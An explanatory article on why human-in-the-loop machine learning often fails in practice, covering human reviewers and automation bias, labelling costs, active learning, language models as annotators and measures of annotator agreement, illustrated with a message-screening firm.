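# Why human-in-the-loop machine learning often fails in practice

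## What people do in a human-in-the-loop system

A human-in-the-loop system is a machine-learning system in which a person must act before the system can learn or before its output can take effect. The person may label training examples, correct labels a model has suggested, decide a case after seeing the model's recommendation, or approve an action that an AI system is about to take. Hospitals, banks and benefits offices use such systems, and governments often require them. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that more than forty government policies in the United States require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or human involvement in them.

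### Classifiers, scores and thresholds

Many of these systems are built around a classifier, a model that sorts cases into classes, such as emails into "spam" or "not spam" and scans into "tumour" or "no tumour". A classifier learns from labelled examples, past cases with the right answer attached. During training, a program runs the examples through the model, measures how far each output is from the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this until further passes stop helping. The model learns whatever features of the examples go together with the label, without anyone writing a rule for what spam looks like. If the people who wrote the labels all made the same mistake, the model learns that mistake too.

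Engineers also use labels to test the finished model on examples it did not see in training. The labels they treat as correct are called ground truth. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* defines ground truth as reality but lists ways it can be wrong, including faulty records, badly calibrated instruments, and human raters who judge the same thing differently. A model therefore scores higher on the test if it repeats an annotator's errors than if it avoids them.

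A typical classifier gives each new case a score between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the case belongs to the class of interest. Somebody has to choose a threshold and treat every case above it as positive. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page of its machine-learning course, gives the example of two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. Google's machine-learning glossary describes a patient whose score for a disease stays at 0.95 from one year to the next while the threshold rises from 0.94 to 0.97. The patient is classified as ill in the first year and well in the second, although only the threshold has changed.

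### An example: screening messages

Suppose people send 10,000 messages a day on a firm's service, and 200 of them (2%) break its rules against threats, fraud or abuse. A classifier scores every message and flags those above a threshold. A small team of moderators, who cannot read all 10,000, reviews the flagged messages, and the rest go through. Each message then has one of four outcomes.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
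|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** (200 a day) | True positive: a moderator sees it and can remove it | False negative: it reaches its target and no moderator sees it |
| **Harmless** (9,800 a day) | False positive: it takes up a moderator's time, and the sender may lose a legitimate message | True negative: it goes through, as it should |

Raising the threshold generally means fewer messages are flagged, so moderators read fewer harmless messages but also see fewer of the harmful ones. Lowering it has the opposite effect. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error unless the classifier separates harmful from harmless messages perfectly.

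Because only 2% of messages are harmful, a classifier that flagged nothing would be correct on 9,800 of 10,000 messages, an accuracy of 98%, and would be useless. Harmless messages are so numerous that even small error rates on them create a lot of work. For every 1% of harmless messages that the classifier flags by mistake, the moderators get 98 more to read, about half the number of harmful messages in the whole day.

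The table also shows that moderators can correct false positives but not false negatives, which never reach them.

### Four jobs

Before the firm can train a classifier it needs labels, so it hires annotators to read several thousand old messages and mark each as harmful or harmless. Their knowledge lets them recognize that the same sentence is a threat from a stranger and a joke between two old friends, and apply a rule to a case that its drafters did not foresee. Annotators do a similar job for language models. According to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open-data portal, they compare pairs of answers from a model and say which is better, and developers train a second model on these preferences and use it to steer the first. Both designs depend on the assumptions that annotators know the rules, read the last item of a shift as carefully as the first, and would mostly agree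 with one another.

Labelling from scratch is slow, so a firm that already has a model can have it suggest labels, which annotators then accept or change. This is called pre-annotation, and Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) write in *Bias in the Loop* that it can cut annotation work from weeks to days. The annotator's main job is then to catch errors, and the firm assumes that people judge as well when checking a suggested answer as when starting with a blank form. One reason to doubt this is anchoring, the pull of the first answer people see on the answer they then give. Another is effort, since accepting a suggestion often takes one click and changing it takes several.

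Annotators checking a model's suggestions can make two kinds of error. Undercorrection is leaving a wrong suggestion in place, and its rate is the share of wrong suggestions accepted. Overcorrection is changing a right suggestion to a wrong one, and its rate is the share of right suggestions rejected. Both rates need watching because they apply to groups of very different sizes. For example, if 10 of 100 suggestions are wrong and an annotator corrects 6 of them, the undercorrection rate is 40%. If the annotator also changes 6 of the 90 right suggestions to wrong ones, the overcorrection rate is under 7%, but the batch has as many errors as before the check.

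Once the classifier is in live use, the person who checks it becomes a reviewer, and mistakes affect particular people. One such reviewer is the moderator who decides whether to remove a flagged message. Another is the official in an example from datos.gob.es. Software extracts the data from an application for social benefits, compares them with other records and drafts a decision, which the official then validates and signs.

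Reviewers, like annotators, are there partly to catch errors. Crootof and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS to look for benefit fraud. Without any employee's involvement, the program flagged people, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unread, charged those who did not answer, and began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93% of these findings were wrong. Where an employee had reviewed the finding, 44% were wrong, which makes the review a poor check. The reviewed cases may have differed from the others in ways that make the employees look better or worse than they were, so the gap does not show how much review helped.

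Reviewers can also supply facts that the model lacks. For example, a program that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that the surgeon can give a blood transfusion. This is reasonable for most patients, but a physician who knows that a patient is a Jehovah's Witness and will refuse a transfusion can discount the estimate.

A human reviewer can also be held accountable for decisions. If a benefits claim goes wrong, the claimant and the courts want a person who can explain the decision and take responsibility for it. Crootof and colleagues think it is legitimate to hold the reviewer responsible, provided that the reviewer has the power, information, judgment and time to make the final decision. These conditions are demanding, and a firm can easily name someone as responsible without meeting them.

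Live review also assumes that reviewers keep using their own judgment with the machine's answer in front of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation, or to do nothing because none came, despite available evidence that the machine is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on AI risks, describes both forms: people overlook problems that the system failed to flag, and they act on its bad advice. A moderator with this bias removes a harmless message because it carries a flag. (How strong the effect is, and what reduces it, is a matter for experiments on the design of review.)

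The newest of the four jobs is to approve the actions of an AI agent, such as running commands, editing files or sending emails. The firm might have an agent that must ask a moderator before it suspends a repeat offender's account. The moderator is supposed to know facts that affect the consequences, such as that the account belongs to a charity that reposts abusive messages to report them. The design assumes that the moderator can tell from a short request what the action will do, gives the fortieth request of the day as much thought as the first, and is asked at the right points. An agent may take dozens of small steps toward a result, each of which looks harmless, and a person who approves them one by one may never see their combined effect. The usual categories of oversight do not help much here because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, they were made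 for a classifier that hands its output to a human.

### In the loop, or watching from outside it

These terms describe how directly a person takes part in a decision. *Key terms*, the Australian government's glossary for AI agents, defines a human in the loop as someone who reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision, and a human on the loop as someone who supervises a system running by itself and intervenes when needed. Some writers add a human over the loop, or in command, who sets the system's aims and limits and looks at its results in bulk.

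Whether people are in the loop or on it determines what happens when they do nothing. If the firm's moderators are in the loop, they must confirm each removal, so flagged messages stay up while they are away. If they are on the loop, the classifier removes flagged messages at once and the moderators can restore them, so wrong removals stand until a moderator notices them. The second arrangement is much faster, and datos.gob.es recommends it where volumes are too high for a person to look at each case, giving fraud detection and content filtering as examples. But it requires a different skill, because the moderators must notice errors, unprompted, in a long stream of mostly correct decisions.

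Crootof and colleagues count anyone who can intervene in an individual decision as in the loop, including some people whom others would describe as on the loop. They also use the example of a lift to show that the answer depends on how the loop is defined. If the task is only to move the cabin to the requested floor, no human has been in the loop since lift operators left, but if it includes choosing the floor, every passenger is in the loop. The message-screening firm's system is ambiguous in the same way. The firm can truthfully tell a regulator that a human decides on every flagged message, although no human decides on the others, which are the great majority.

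Their definition deliberately doesn't require the person to be effective, because laws often put people in the loop without making sure they can do the job. The EU's AI Act goes further for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Their control is only nominal unless they can do these things in practice at the speed at which cases arrive.

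### Who is assisting whom

The term "human-in-the-loop" is also ambiguous about who makes the final decision. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022), a study of content moderation, notes that the term often refers to training, where people give the model input to improve it, and that decision-making in which a person makes the final call after seeing a prediction is called "machine-in-the-loop" or "algorithm-in-the-loop".

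*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) argues that many systems labelled "human-in-the-loop" should be called "AI-in-the-loop", because the human is in control and the AI is there to help. In one of its examples, a video service recommends clips and people correct it when it shows something unsuitable. The service takes the corrections into account but still chooses the clips. In another, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee injury, and an AI system suggests reconsidering because of the diabetes. The physician then either explains that the acute pain comes first or changes the prescription. The paper counts only the video service as human-in-the-loop, because it would still choose clips without the people, whereas the physician would still treat the patient without the AI.

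This is nearly the reverse of the Australian definition, under which a physician who makes the final decision is the prime example of a human in the loop. A buyer who reads "human-in-the-loop" in a vendor's brochure therefore learns very little about who makes the final decision.

The distinction is harder to apply than the two cases suggest. Natarajan and colleagues class fraud detection as automation, with the AI flagging transactions and humans confirming them. But if nothing happens to a transaction until a human confirms the flag, the human makes the final decision, at least formally. The firm's moderators are in the same position. Whether they actually decide or just approve the classifier's output depends on how often they would overrule it and whether they have time to find out when they should. Natarajan and colleagues also acknowledge that one kind of system is usually nested inside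 the other. In diagnosis, for example, a well-defined subtask such as spotting drug interactions suits automation, while the wider task needs a person in charge.

The classification determines how to test the system. They argue that accuracy and similar measures are a reasonable test if the AI decides. If a person decides with the AI's help, evaluators should measure the result that the person reaches, such as the patient's health, and remove parts of the system one at a time to see what each contributes. For the firm, this would mean counting the harmful messages that still reach people and the harmless ones that moderators remove, with and without the classifier's flags. The classifier's accuracy, which is the figure a vendor is most likely to supply, doesn't measure what the moderators do with those flags.

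## Estimating the labelling work and choosing what to label

Suppose the message-screening firm wants 500 messages that break its rules. Only 2% of messages do, so annotators have to read about 25,000 randomly drawn messages to find that many. If three people label each message and a label takes one minute, the work takes 1,250 hours, or about eight months for one full-time employee.

The basic labelling time is the number of items times the labels per item times the time per label. Annotators also need training in the rules, and a senior person has to settle the label where annotators disagree (adjudication). If the firm changes a rule partway through, perhaps because nobody had thought about threats made as jokes, annotators must relabel messages they have already done. The table gives a rough budget based on illustrative assumptions, which the firm should replace with its own.

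| Work | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 annotators, 8 hours each | 80 |
| Labelling | 25,000 messages, 3 labels each, 1 minute a label | 1,250 |
| Adjudication | Annotators split on 10% of messages, 3 minutes each to settle | 125 |
| Relabelling | A rule changes after a fifth of the labelling, which starts again | 250 |
| **Total** | | **1,705** |

The total depends heavily on the 2% rate, which the firm may not know in advance. A pilot of 500 random messages would contain about 10 harmful ones on average, but it could easily contain 4 or 16 by chance. The firm would then estimate the rate at 0.8% or 3.2%, and plan to label 62,500 or 15,600 messages.

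### Time and pay

Labelling one item can take anywhere from seconds to more than half an hour, depending on the task. Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, hired crowd workers to sort 3,000 short texts by category and told them to expect 20 to 25 hours of work, or 24 to 30 seconds a text. For longer documents, *From Variance to Invariance* (2026) allowed students 4 minutes per document on one task and 10 on another. For *When Reviews Disagree* (2026), annotators needed 30 to 40 minutes to look for contradictions between two peer reviews of a scientific paper. Checking can take nearly as long as labelling. For *ORCA* (2026), a test of how well language models translate data-science code, annotators spent about 20 minutes on each simpler translation, and verification took another 15.

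The firm's 1,250 hours would fall to about 420 if each label took 20 seconds, and rise to 3,750 if annotators had to read the surrounding conversation and took three minutes. A pilot gives the best estimate of the time per label, but *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that people speed up over roughly their first 25 tweets, so the firm should leave each annotator's first 25 or so out of the average.

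Published pay in 2025 and 2026 ranges from about $5 to $30 an hour. Totakura and colleagues paid 4 cents a text, or $4.80 to $6 an hour, and paid nothing to anyone who labelled fewer than 3,000 texts. *LexPilot* (2026) paid Chinese undergraduates $7 an hour and people with a master's degree in law $15. ORCA paid data scientists with five to ten years' experience $24, and *KoBLEX* (2025) paid Korean legal experts about $30. At these rates, the firm's 1,705 hours would cost about $8,500 to $51,000.

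Paying annotators by the item makes the budget predictable but rewards haste. *When Reviews Disagree* paid by the hour because the reviews differed so much in length and difficulty that a flat price per pair would have been unfair to annotators who got the hard ones.

### Fatigue, drift and order

Annotation quality can fall during a project, but the budget assumes that annotators work as well in the last week as in the first. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Agreement between the students fell from 0.92 in the first batch of 500 to 0.60 in the seventh (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). Two of them gave the same label to longer and longer runs of tweets, which suggests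 they had stopped thinking about each one.

All three students also sped up, from about 20 seconds a tweet in training to under 9, but speed does not seem to explain the fall in agreement. They were as quick on tweets they agreed about as on those they disagreed about, and they sped up most while agreement was still high.

Timing was much more closely associated with agreement. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when more than a day separated the first and last labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people who label at the same time are in a similar state and judge borderline cases similarly, so they recommend a fixed time window for labelling each batch. But students who label a tweet within the same minute may also be talking to each other, which would raise agreement without improving the labels. Simultaneous labelling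 was also most common in the early batches, so the study can't separate its effect from that of tiredness.

Annotators can also drift from their own earlier standard. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) measured this by including 80 hidden repeats among the uses of antithesis in research papers that two annotators judged. One annotator gave the same label both times to 61 of the 80 items, and the other to 67. The second annotator also called 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in the next, which was done on a different day, although the rate was steady within each batch.

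If one of the firm's annotators shifted like that, and the firm had handed out January's messages before June's, the labels would show a rise in abuse that never happened. Shuffling the messages spreads the drift evenly over both months. Repeating 5% of the messages without telling the annotators would then show how large the drift is, and would add only about 60 hours.

The order of items and questions affects labels even when annotators aren't tired. In *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn found in three crowdsourced datasets that the label people gave one item influenced the label they gave the next. In an experiment described in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators judged whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when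 it came second. A firm that changes its labelling screen halfway through a project may therefore change the labels it treats as ground truth.

Project managers deal with fatigue mainly by limiting hours. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), a laboratory study, found that people began to show signs of fatigue after an hour. *When Reviews Disagree* capped work at six hours a day, and *MRMR* (2025) advised annotators to answer no more than ten questions a day, at 10 minutes each. These limits are sensible guesses, since neither project compared them with a longer day. Limiting hours also lengthens the schedule. Ten annotators working four hours a day would need more than six weeks to complete the firm's 1,250 hours of work.

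### Active learning

About 24,500 of the firm's 25,000 messages are harmless, most of them obviously so. Active learning is a way of choosing what to label so that annotators spend less time on examples that would do little to improve the model.

1. Annotators label a small random sample, and engineers train a first classifier on it.
2. The classifier scores every message in the unlabelled pool.
3. A program picks the messages whose scores are the most uncertain.
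4. Annotators label those messages.
5. Engineers retrain the classifier on all the labels so far and go back to step 2, until the money runs out or accuracy on a separate test set stops rising.

With two classes, the classifier is least certain about messages with scores nearest 0.5. With more classes, a common measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives each class, summed over all classes. Entropy is highest when the classes look equally likely. In the two-class case, using base-2 logarithms, a message scored 0.5 has an entropy of 1 and a message scored 0.98 has an entropy of 0.14, so the first goes to the annotators and the second stays in the pool. Another rule, query by committee, trains several models on different samples of the labelled data and picks the items on which their predictions differ most.

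The promised saving is large when one class is rare. If one in five of the selected messages were harmful, instead of one in fifty, the firm would find its 500 harmful messages after labelling 2,500, which would take 125 hours. *Deep Active Learning for Lung Disease Severity Classification from Chest X-rays* (2025) shows the effect on a smaller scale. Only about 13% of its images were normal. Entropy sampling picked more of these than random sampling, and the resulting classifier had an error rate of 6%, compared with 11% for a classifier trained on the same number of random images. When the task was to sort images into normal, moderate and severe, the best selection rule reduced the error rate from 33% to 28%.

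### Why the savings often fail to appear

Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, tested whether such gains carry over from one task and model to another. They simulated active learning on four labelled text datasets with three kinds of classifier. Each classifier started with a random 2.5% of the pool and selected more texts until it had 10% or 20%. Active learning beat random sampling of equally many texts in only 60.9% of comparisons. At least one selection rule beat random sampling in 75% of cases, but the winning rule varied, and a firm has to pick its rule before it can see the result.

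Data selected using one model also often failed to help another. When Lowell and colleagues trained a model on data selected using a different one, the result beat training on random data only 37.5% of the time. On customer reviews, for example, one neural network reached 74.1% accuracy with random texts and 71.5% with texts selected using another network. This is probably because each model is uncertain about different items. Firms tend to keep labelled data longer than they keep any model, so data selected for this year's classifier may be worse than random data for training its replacement. Active learning did better at marking the names of people, places and organisations in text. The gains there were consistent and remained when the model changed, though most were under two points out of 100.

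The classifiers in that experiment are old, but selection methods are still inconsistent with newer ones, which are already trained on large amounts of text before they are given any labels. Totakura and colleagues tried eight methods with BERT, one of these newer models, and none was reliably the best across three datasets. On news articles, accuracy hardly rose after the first 500 labels, whatever the method, so the firm would have paid for labels it didn't need.

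Published gains are also hard to trust. *The Speed-up Factor* (2026), which reviewed 306 papers, reports that researchers mostly emulate active learning on data that already has labels instead of having people label new data. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that the published performance of random sampling varies by as much as 13% between studies that use the same data and settings, so a gain of a few points over a single random run may be luck.

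Emulation doesn't account for the extra time people may need to label items that a model finds hard, which are often hard for people too. In *dopanim*, Herde, Huseljic and colleagues (2024) recorded how long 20 people took to label photographs of animals that are easy to confuse. Uncertainty sampling gave higher accuracy for the same number of labels, but the images it picked took almost a second longer each to label. The test probably made the method look better than it would in practice, because the classifier was trained on the correct labels, whereas the annotators were right only about 67% of the time.

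Totakura and colleagues trained on real crowd labels, whose average accuracy ranged from 56% for film genres to 79% for consumer complaints. In the film task, the method that performed worst collected about 28 labels a round, of which 13 were right. The best method had several people label each film, so it labelled only 4 films a round, 3 of them correctly. Extra labels can't correct every item, though. All the annotators contradicted the ground truth on 89 of the 3,000 news items, including a report on currency traders' view of the dollar that the dataset files under "World" and nine out of ten annotators filed under "Business". In that case the ground truth looks more doubtful than the annotators' labels.

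The firm's random starting sample of 500 messages would contain only about 10 harmful ones. If none of these were romance scams, for example, the classifier might confidently score every romance scam as harmless, and uncertainty sampling would never select one for labelling.

It also couldn't test the classifier on messages that active learning had picked, because those are unusually difficult and contain far too many harmful ones. It would need a separate, random test set. To include 100 harmful messages, that set would have to contain about 5,000 messages, which would take 250 hours to label at three labels each. Adding the 125 hours for the selected messages brings the total to 375 hours, which is still far below 1,250 but three times the estimate for the selected messages alone.

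Annotators may also have to wait while the classifier retrains and the program picks the next batch. In Totakura and colleagues' tests, picking alone took from a few seconds to more than 20 minutes a round, depending on the method. Practitioners complained about waiting in a 2009 survey, but the complaint has faded. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of survey respondents would accept a wait of a day.

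The other complaints from 2009 persist. Between December 2024 and January 2025, Romberg and colleagues surveyed 144 people who work on language technology and found that active learning is complex to set up, the tools seem inadequate and nobody can reliably predict the savings. Among respondents who had faced a shortage of labels but had not tried active learning, 49% said they lacked the expertise and 37% expected setting it up to take too much work.

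Yet 28 of the 33 respondents who had recently run a project with human annotators would use active learning again. They may be unusually favourable to it, since the survey went to 601 authors of papers on active learning. They judged 91% of their projects successful but found active learning effective in only 67%, so some projects apparently succeeded without much help from it.

The firm has a fairly good case for active learning, because harmful messages are rare and labelling a random sample would waste most of the effort. The case is weaker if the classes are balanced or the firm expects to change models soon. A small trial comparing active learning with random sampling would help the firm decide, although Lowell and colleagues warn that an early advantage for active learning may not last.

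### Language models as annotators

The firm could instead put its rules into a prompt and have a large language model label the messages. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that three labels from crowd workers cost £0.41 per example. It estimates that a language model costs $0.0025 per example on the user's own machines and about $0.36 through GPT-5.2 Pro, one of OpenAI's more expensive models. Labelling 25,000 messages would therefore cost roughly £10,000 with crowd workers and between $60 and $9,000 with a model.

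A language model could also replace the classifier and screen the live messages. At 10,000 messages a day, this would cost $25 a day at the lower price and $3,600 a day at the higher one, so a small trained classifier may still be worth having.

Language models often produce good labels. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) cites several studies in which they outperformed human annotators at sorting texts by topic, relevance or framing. On the Setswana tweets, OpenAI's GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, matched the students' majority label 62.5% of the time after seeing a few examples. Abdulmumin and colleagues trained smaller models on about 2,800 of the labels the students had spent weeks producing, and the best of these matched the majority label 56.7% of the time.

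Results are less dependable where the rules are complicated or the judgement is subjective. *Observational Equivalence* cites work in which models struggled to follow political scientists' detailed coding rules. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites research in which small changes to the prompt altered the labels, and models did worse on hate speech and sarcasm because they relied on surface cues. The firm faces a similar problem, since it has to tell a threat from a joke between friends.

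Language models, like people, are sensitive to how the task is set out. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language under 12 designs, which varied the order of the questions and whether tweets came singly or in sixes, among other things. The labels were reliable but depended on the design. That reliability may be falsely reassuring, because if the firm asks the same model three times and gets the same answer, the model may have made the same mistake each time. Three people are more likely to make different mistakes.

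Even a small share of wrong labels can do damage if the errors follow a pattern. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that imperfect labels can bias later statistics even when their accuracy appears high. Romberg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baumann and colleagues in which labels from language models led to wrong statistical conclusions in over a third of cases.

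So the firm still needs people to label a sample, if only to find out how good the model is. Using a second language model as the check is risky. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found that tests made of pairs of nearly identical sentences, one acceptable and one not, become easier for language models when a model decides which pairs to keep. This is probably because the model throws out the pairs it gets wrong, and other models tend to get the same ones wrong.

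Human labels are an imperfect standard too. *Observational Equivalence* points out that when a person and a model disagree, either may be wrong, or the text may allow both readings. The Alternative Annotator Test, which other researchers proposed in 2025, therefore compares the model with people instead of with a single answer key. It leaves out one annotator at a time and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining group at least as well as that person does. The firm can run it only if several people have labelled the same messages.

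The firm could also use the random test set of 5,000 messages for this. If the set contained 100 harmful messages and the model found 90, the firm could be fairly confident that the model finds between 84% and 96% of harmful messages overall. The guide also notes that providers can change a cloud model without telling its users, so the firm should keep the human-labelled set and regularly retest the model on it.

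## Getting annotators to give consistent labels

Human labels are a sound standard only if the annotators applied the same rules in the same way. If one annotator marks a message as harmful and another marks it as harmless, either one of them is wrong or the rules allow both answers. Teams usually find out which by testing the rules on a small pilot before paying for the whole job.

1. A manager writes the rules, with examples on both sides of each line.
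2. Several annotators label the same pilot messages independently.
3. The manager measures how far they agree.
4. The annotators discuss the messages they disagreed about, and the manager revises the rules.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with fresh messages until agreement stops rising.

The annotators have to work separately in step 2 because discussion raises agreement even when the rules are unclear. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a paper on training a model with people's choices between summaries, reports that its researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed.

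*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) revised its labelling rules after a pilot of about 50 items, then had five annotators label each item. All five chose different labels from one another on only about 1% of items, which the paper treats as a sign that the rules were clear. This is weak evidence, because five people guessing at random among five categories would all differ only about 4% of the time. A pilot of 50 random messages would be too small for the message-screening firm, since on average only one would be harmful. The firm should add messages that users have reported, although agreement on such a pilot won't predict agreement on ordinary traffic.

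One revision of the guidelines is rarely enough. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) describes relabelling the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes used to test image recognition. The team began with guidelines based on earlier studies of the dataset's problems, but annotators kept finding cases the guidelines didn't cover, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. It also dropped the instruction to label every visible object, because that made the labels depend on how hard each annotator looked. Each revision left some earlier labels out of date, so the team added a second pass through images it had already labelled. The firm's budget allows for one rule change, a fifth of the way through, which may be too few.

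### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the percentage of items that two annotators label the same way, but it is misleading when one class is rare. Suppose two annotators label the same 1,000 messages:

| | Second annotator flags | Second annotator passes |
|---|---|---|
| **First annotator flags** | 10 | 10 |
| **First annotator passes** | 10 | 970 |

They agree on 980 messages, or 98%. But each of them flags 2% of messages, and two people who flagged 2% at random would agree on 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.98 = 96.08% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

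kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or about 0.49. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the level expected by chance, and a negative value is worse than chance. In this example, one annotator passes half of the messages that the other flags.

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators who have labelled the same items. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance). It works for any number of annotators, even if each labels only some of the items, as when ten people share 25,000 messages and each message gets three labels. It can also give more weight to a disagreement between "mild" and "severe" than to one between "mild" and "moderate". In the example above, alpha is also about 0.49.

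Both measures can be alarmingly low when almost every item falls into one class. *PairPref* (2026), a test of how AI systems use stored preferences, had two annotators check 200 pairs of test items. One accepted all 200 and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, yet kappa was 0, because two annotators with those acceptance rates would agree that often by chance. The zero means the data contain no evidence that these annotators would recognise the same exceptions, not that they were careless. A firm with a rare class should therefore look at the counts in the table as well as kappa.

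There is no generally accepted pass mark for agreement between annotators. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had run or done annotation. Most interviewees tried to reach high agreement, partly because outsiders expect it, but acknowledged that agreement doesn't show the labels are correct. Annotators can all misread the rules in the same way. If all the firm's annotators flag messages in which victims quote the abuse they received, kappa will be high and the labels will be wrong. Somebody who knows the purpose of the rules needs to read a sample of the labels on which everyone agreed.

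### Why annotators disagree

A low kappa can have several causes, and each needs a different fix. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which managers often treated every disagreement as an annotator's error and refused to pay large numbers of people, even when the instructions or the data were probably the cause.

Unclear rules and badly designed forms cause disagreements that annotators can resolve by reviewing their answers. The annotators for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, initially gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they reviewed their disagreements, corrected mistakes and treated equally acceptable answers as matches, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements came from different but defensible readings of a comment.

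Some items are ambiguous however good the rules are. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) discusses a task in which annotators decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one example, the first sentence praises a productive and successful year, and the second states that success requires productivity. The answer depends on whether the annotator finds that link plausible. *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested whether such disagreement is just noise by collecting more ratings and varying how much context raters saw. The disagreement very often persisted.

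Extra annotators help with random mistakes. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote of three is right about 90% of the time and a majority vote of five about 94%. If a message can reasonably be read two ways, extra annotators only measure the split more precisely. The firm may do better to show annotators the preceding conversation, or to discard messages that nobody could judge from the text.

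Annotators' backgrounds matter most when they judge what is offensive. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports an experiment in which annotators' first language significantly affected their hate speech labels. *NUTMEG* (2025) cites a finding that conservative annotators are less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. A firm that hires people with similar backgrounds may get high agreement but miss abuse that others would recognise.

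Careless annotators raise the cost of usable labels. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of whether "they" refers to one person or several, had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. This raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $41 to $93, compared with $69 for local students. The students were also more accurate (80.8% against 68.5%), but the student pilot was too small to rule out chance.

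People also contradict themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten participants repeat 75 choices between pairs of chatbot answers three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time, rising to 74% when they had first called it much better and falling to 59% when they had called it slightly better. People whose own choices vary this much can't be expected to agree with each other more often than that. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported this kind of repeat test.

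*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found severe inconsistency in two public datasets. In one, an annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In the other, when an annotator rated the harmfulness of two requests with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. These errors did not cancel out. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, and removing the most inconsistent people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. It is still unknown whether removing them would produce a better model.

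The pattern of disagreement often points to the cause. In the Setswana tweets, Abdulmumin and colleagues found that annotators confused "negative" and "neutral" most often, from the first batch to the last, which they attribute to indirect criticism in Setswana political talk. Agreement fell in the late batches because annotators confused all the labels more often, which suggests they were tired or inattentive. If the firm's annotators keep disagreeing about threats made as jokes, the rule for jokes probably needs work. If one annotator differs from everybody else on everything, that person probably needs training.

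### Choosing between chatbot answers

Agreement is particularly low when annotators choose the better of two chatbot answers, a task on which two people choosing at random would agree half the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes an early OpenAI system of this kind, reports that the annotators who made the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group agreed 77.3% of the time.

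Agreement has been no better in later projects. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Two experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of comparisons. Kappa was about 0.50 for reports on law and 0.35 for reports on the arts. In *ReFigBench* (2026), annotators agreed on 59.1% of 154 comparisons of scientific figures rebuilt as slides. In *AttuneBench* (2026), three people judging emotional conversations agreed on 57.6%, and one pair had a kappa of −0.02.

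Most of this disagreement is about taste. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets of 10,000 and 12,000 pairs of answers, each pair judged by several annotators. Preferences diverged on 39% of pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. In samples of these divergent pairs, the length of the answers was a factor in 38% and 44% of cases, and mistakes in the answers in only 14% and 24%. These shares are approximate, because the researchers' agreement with each other on the causes was limited, with a kappa of about 0.59.

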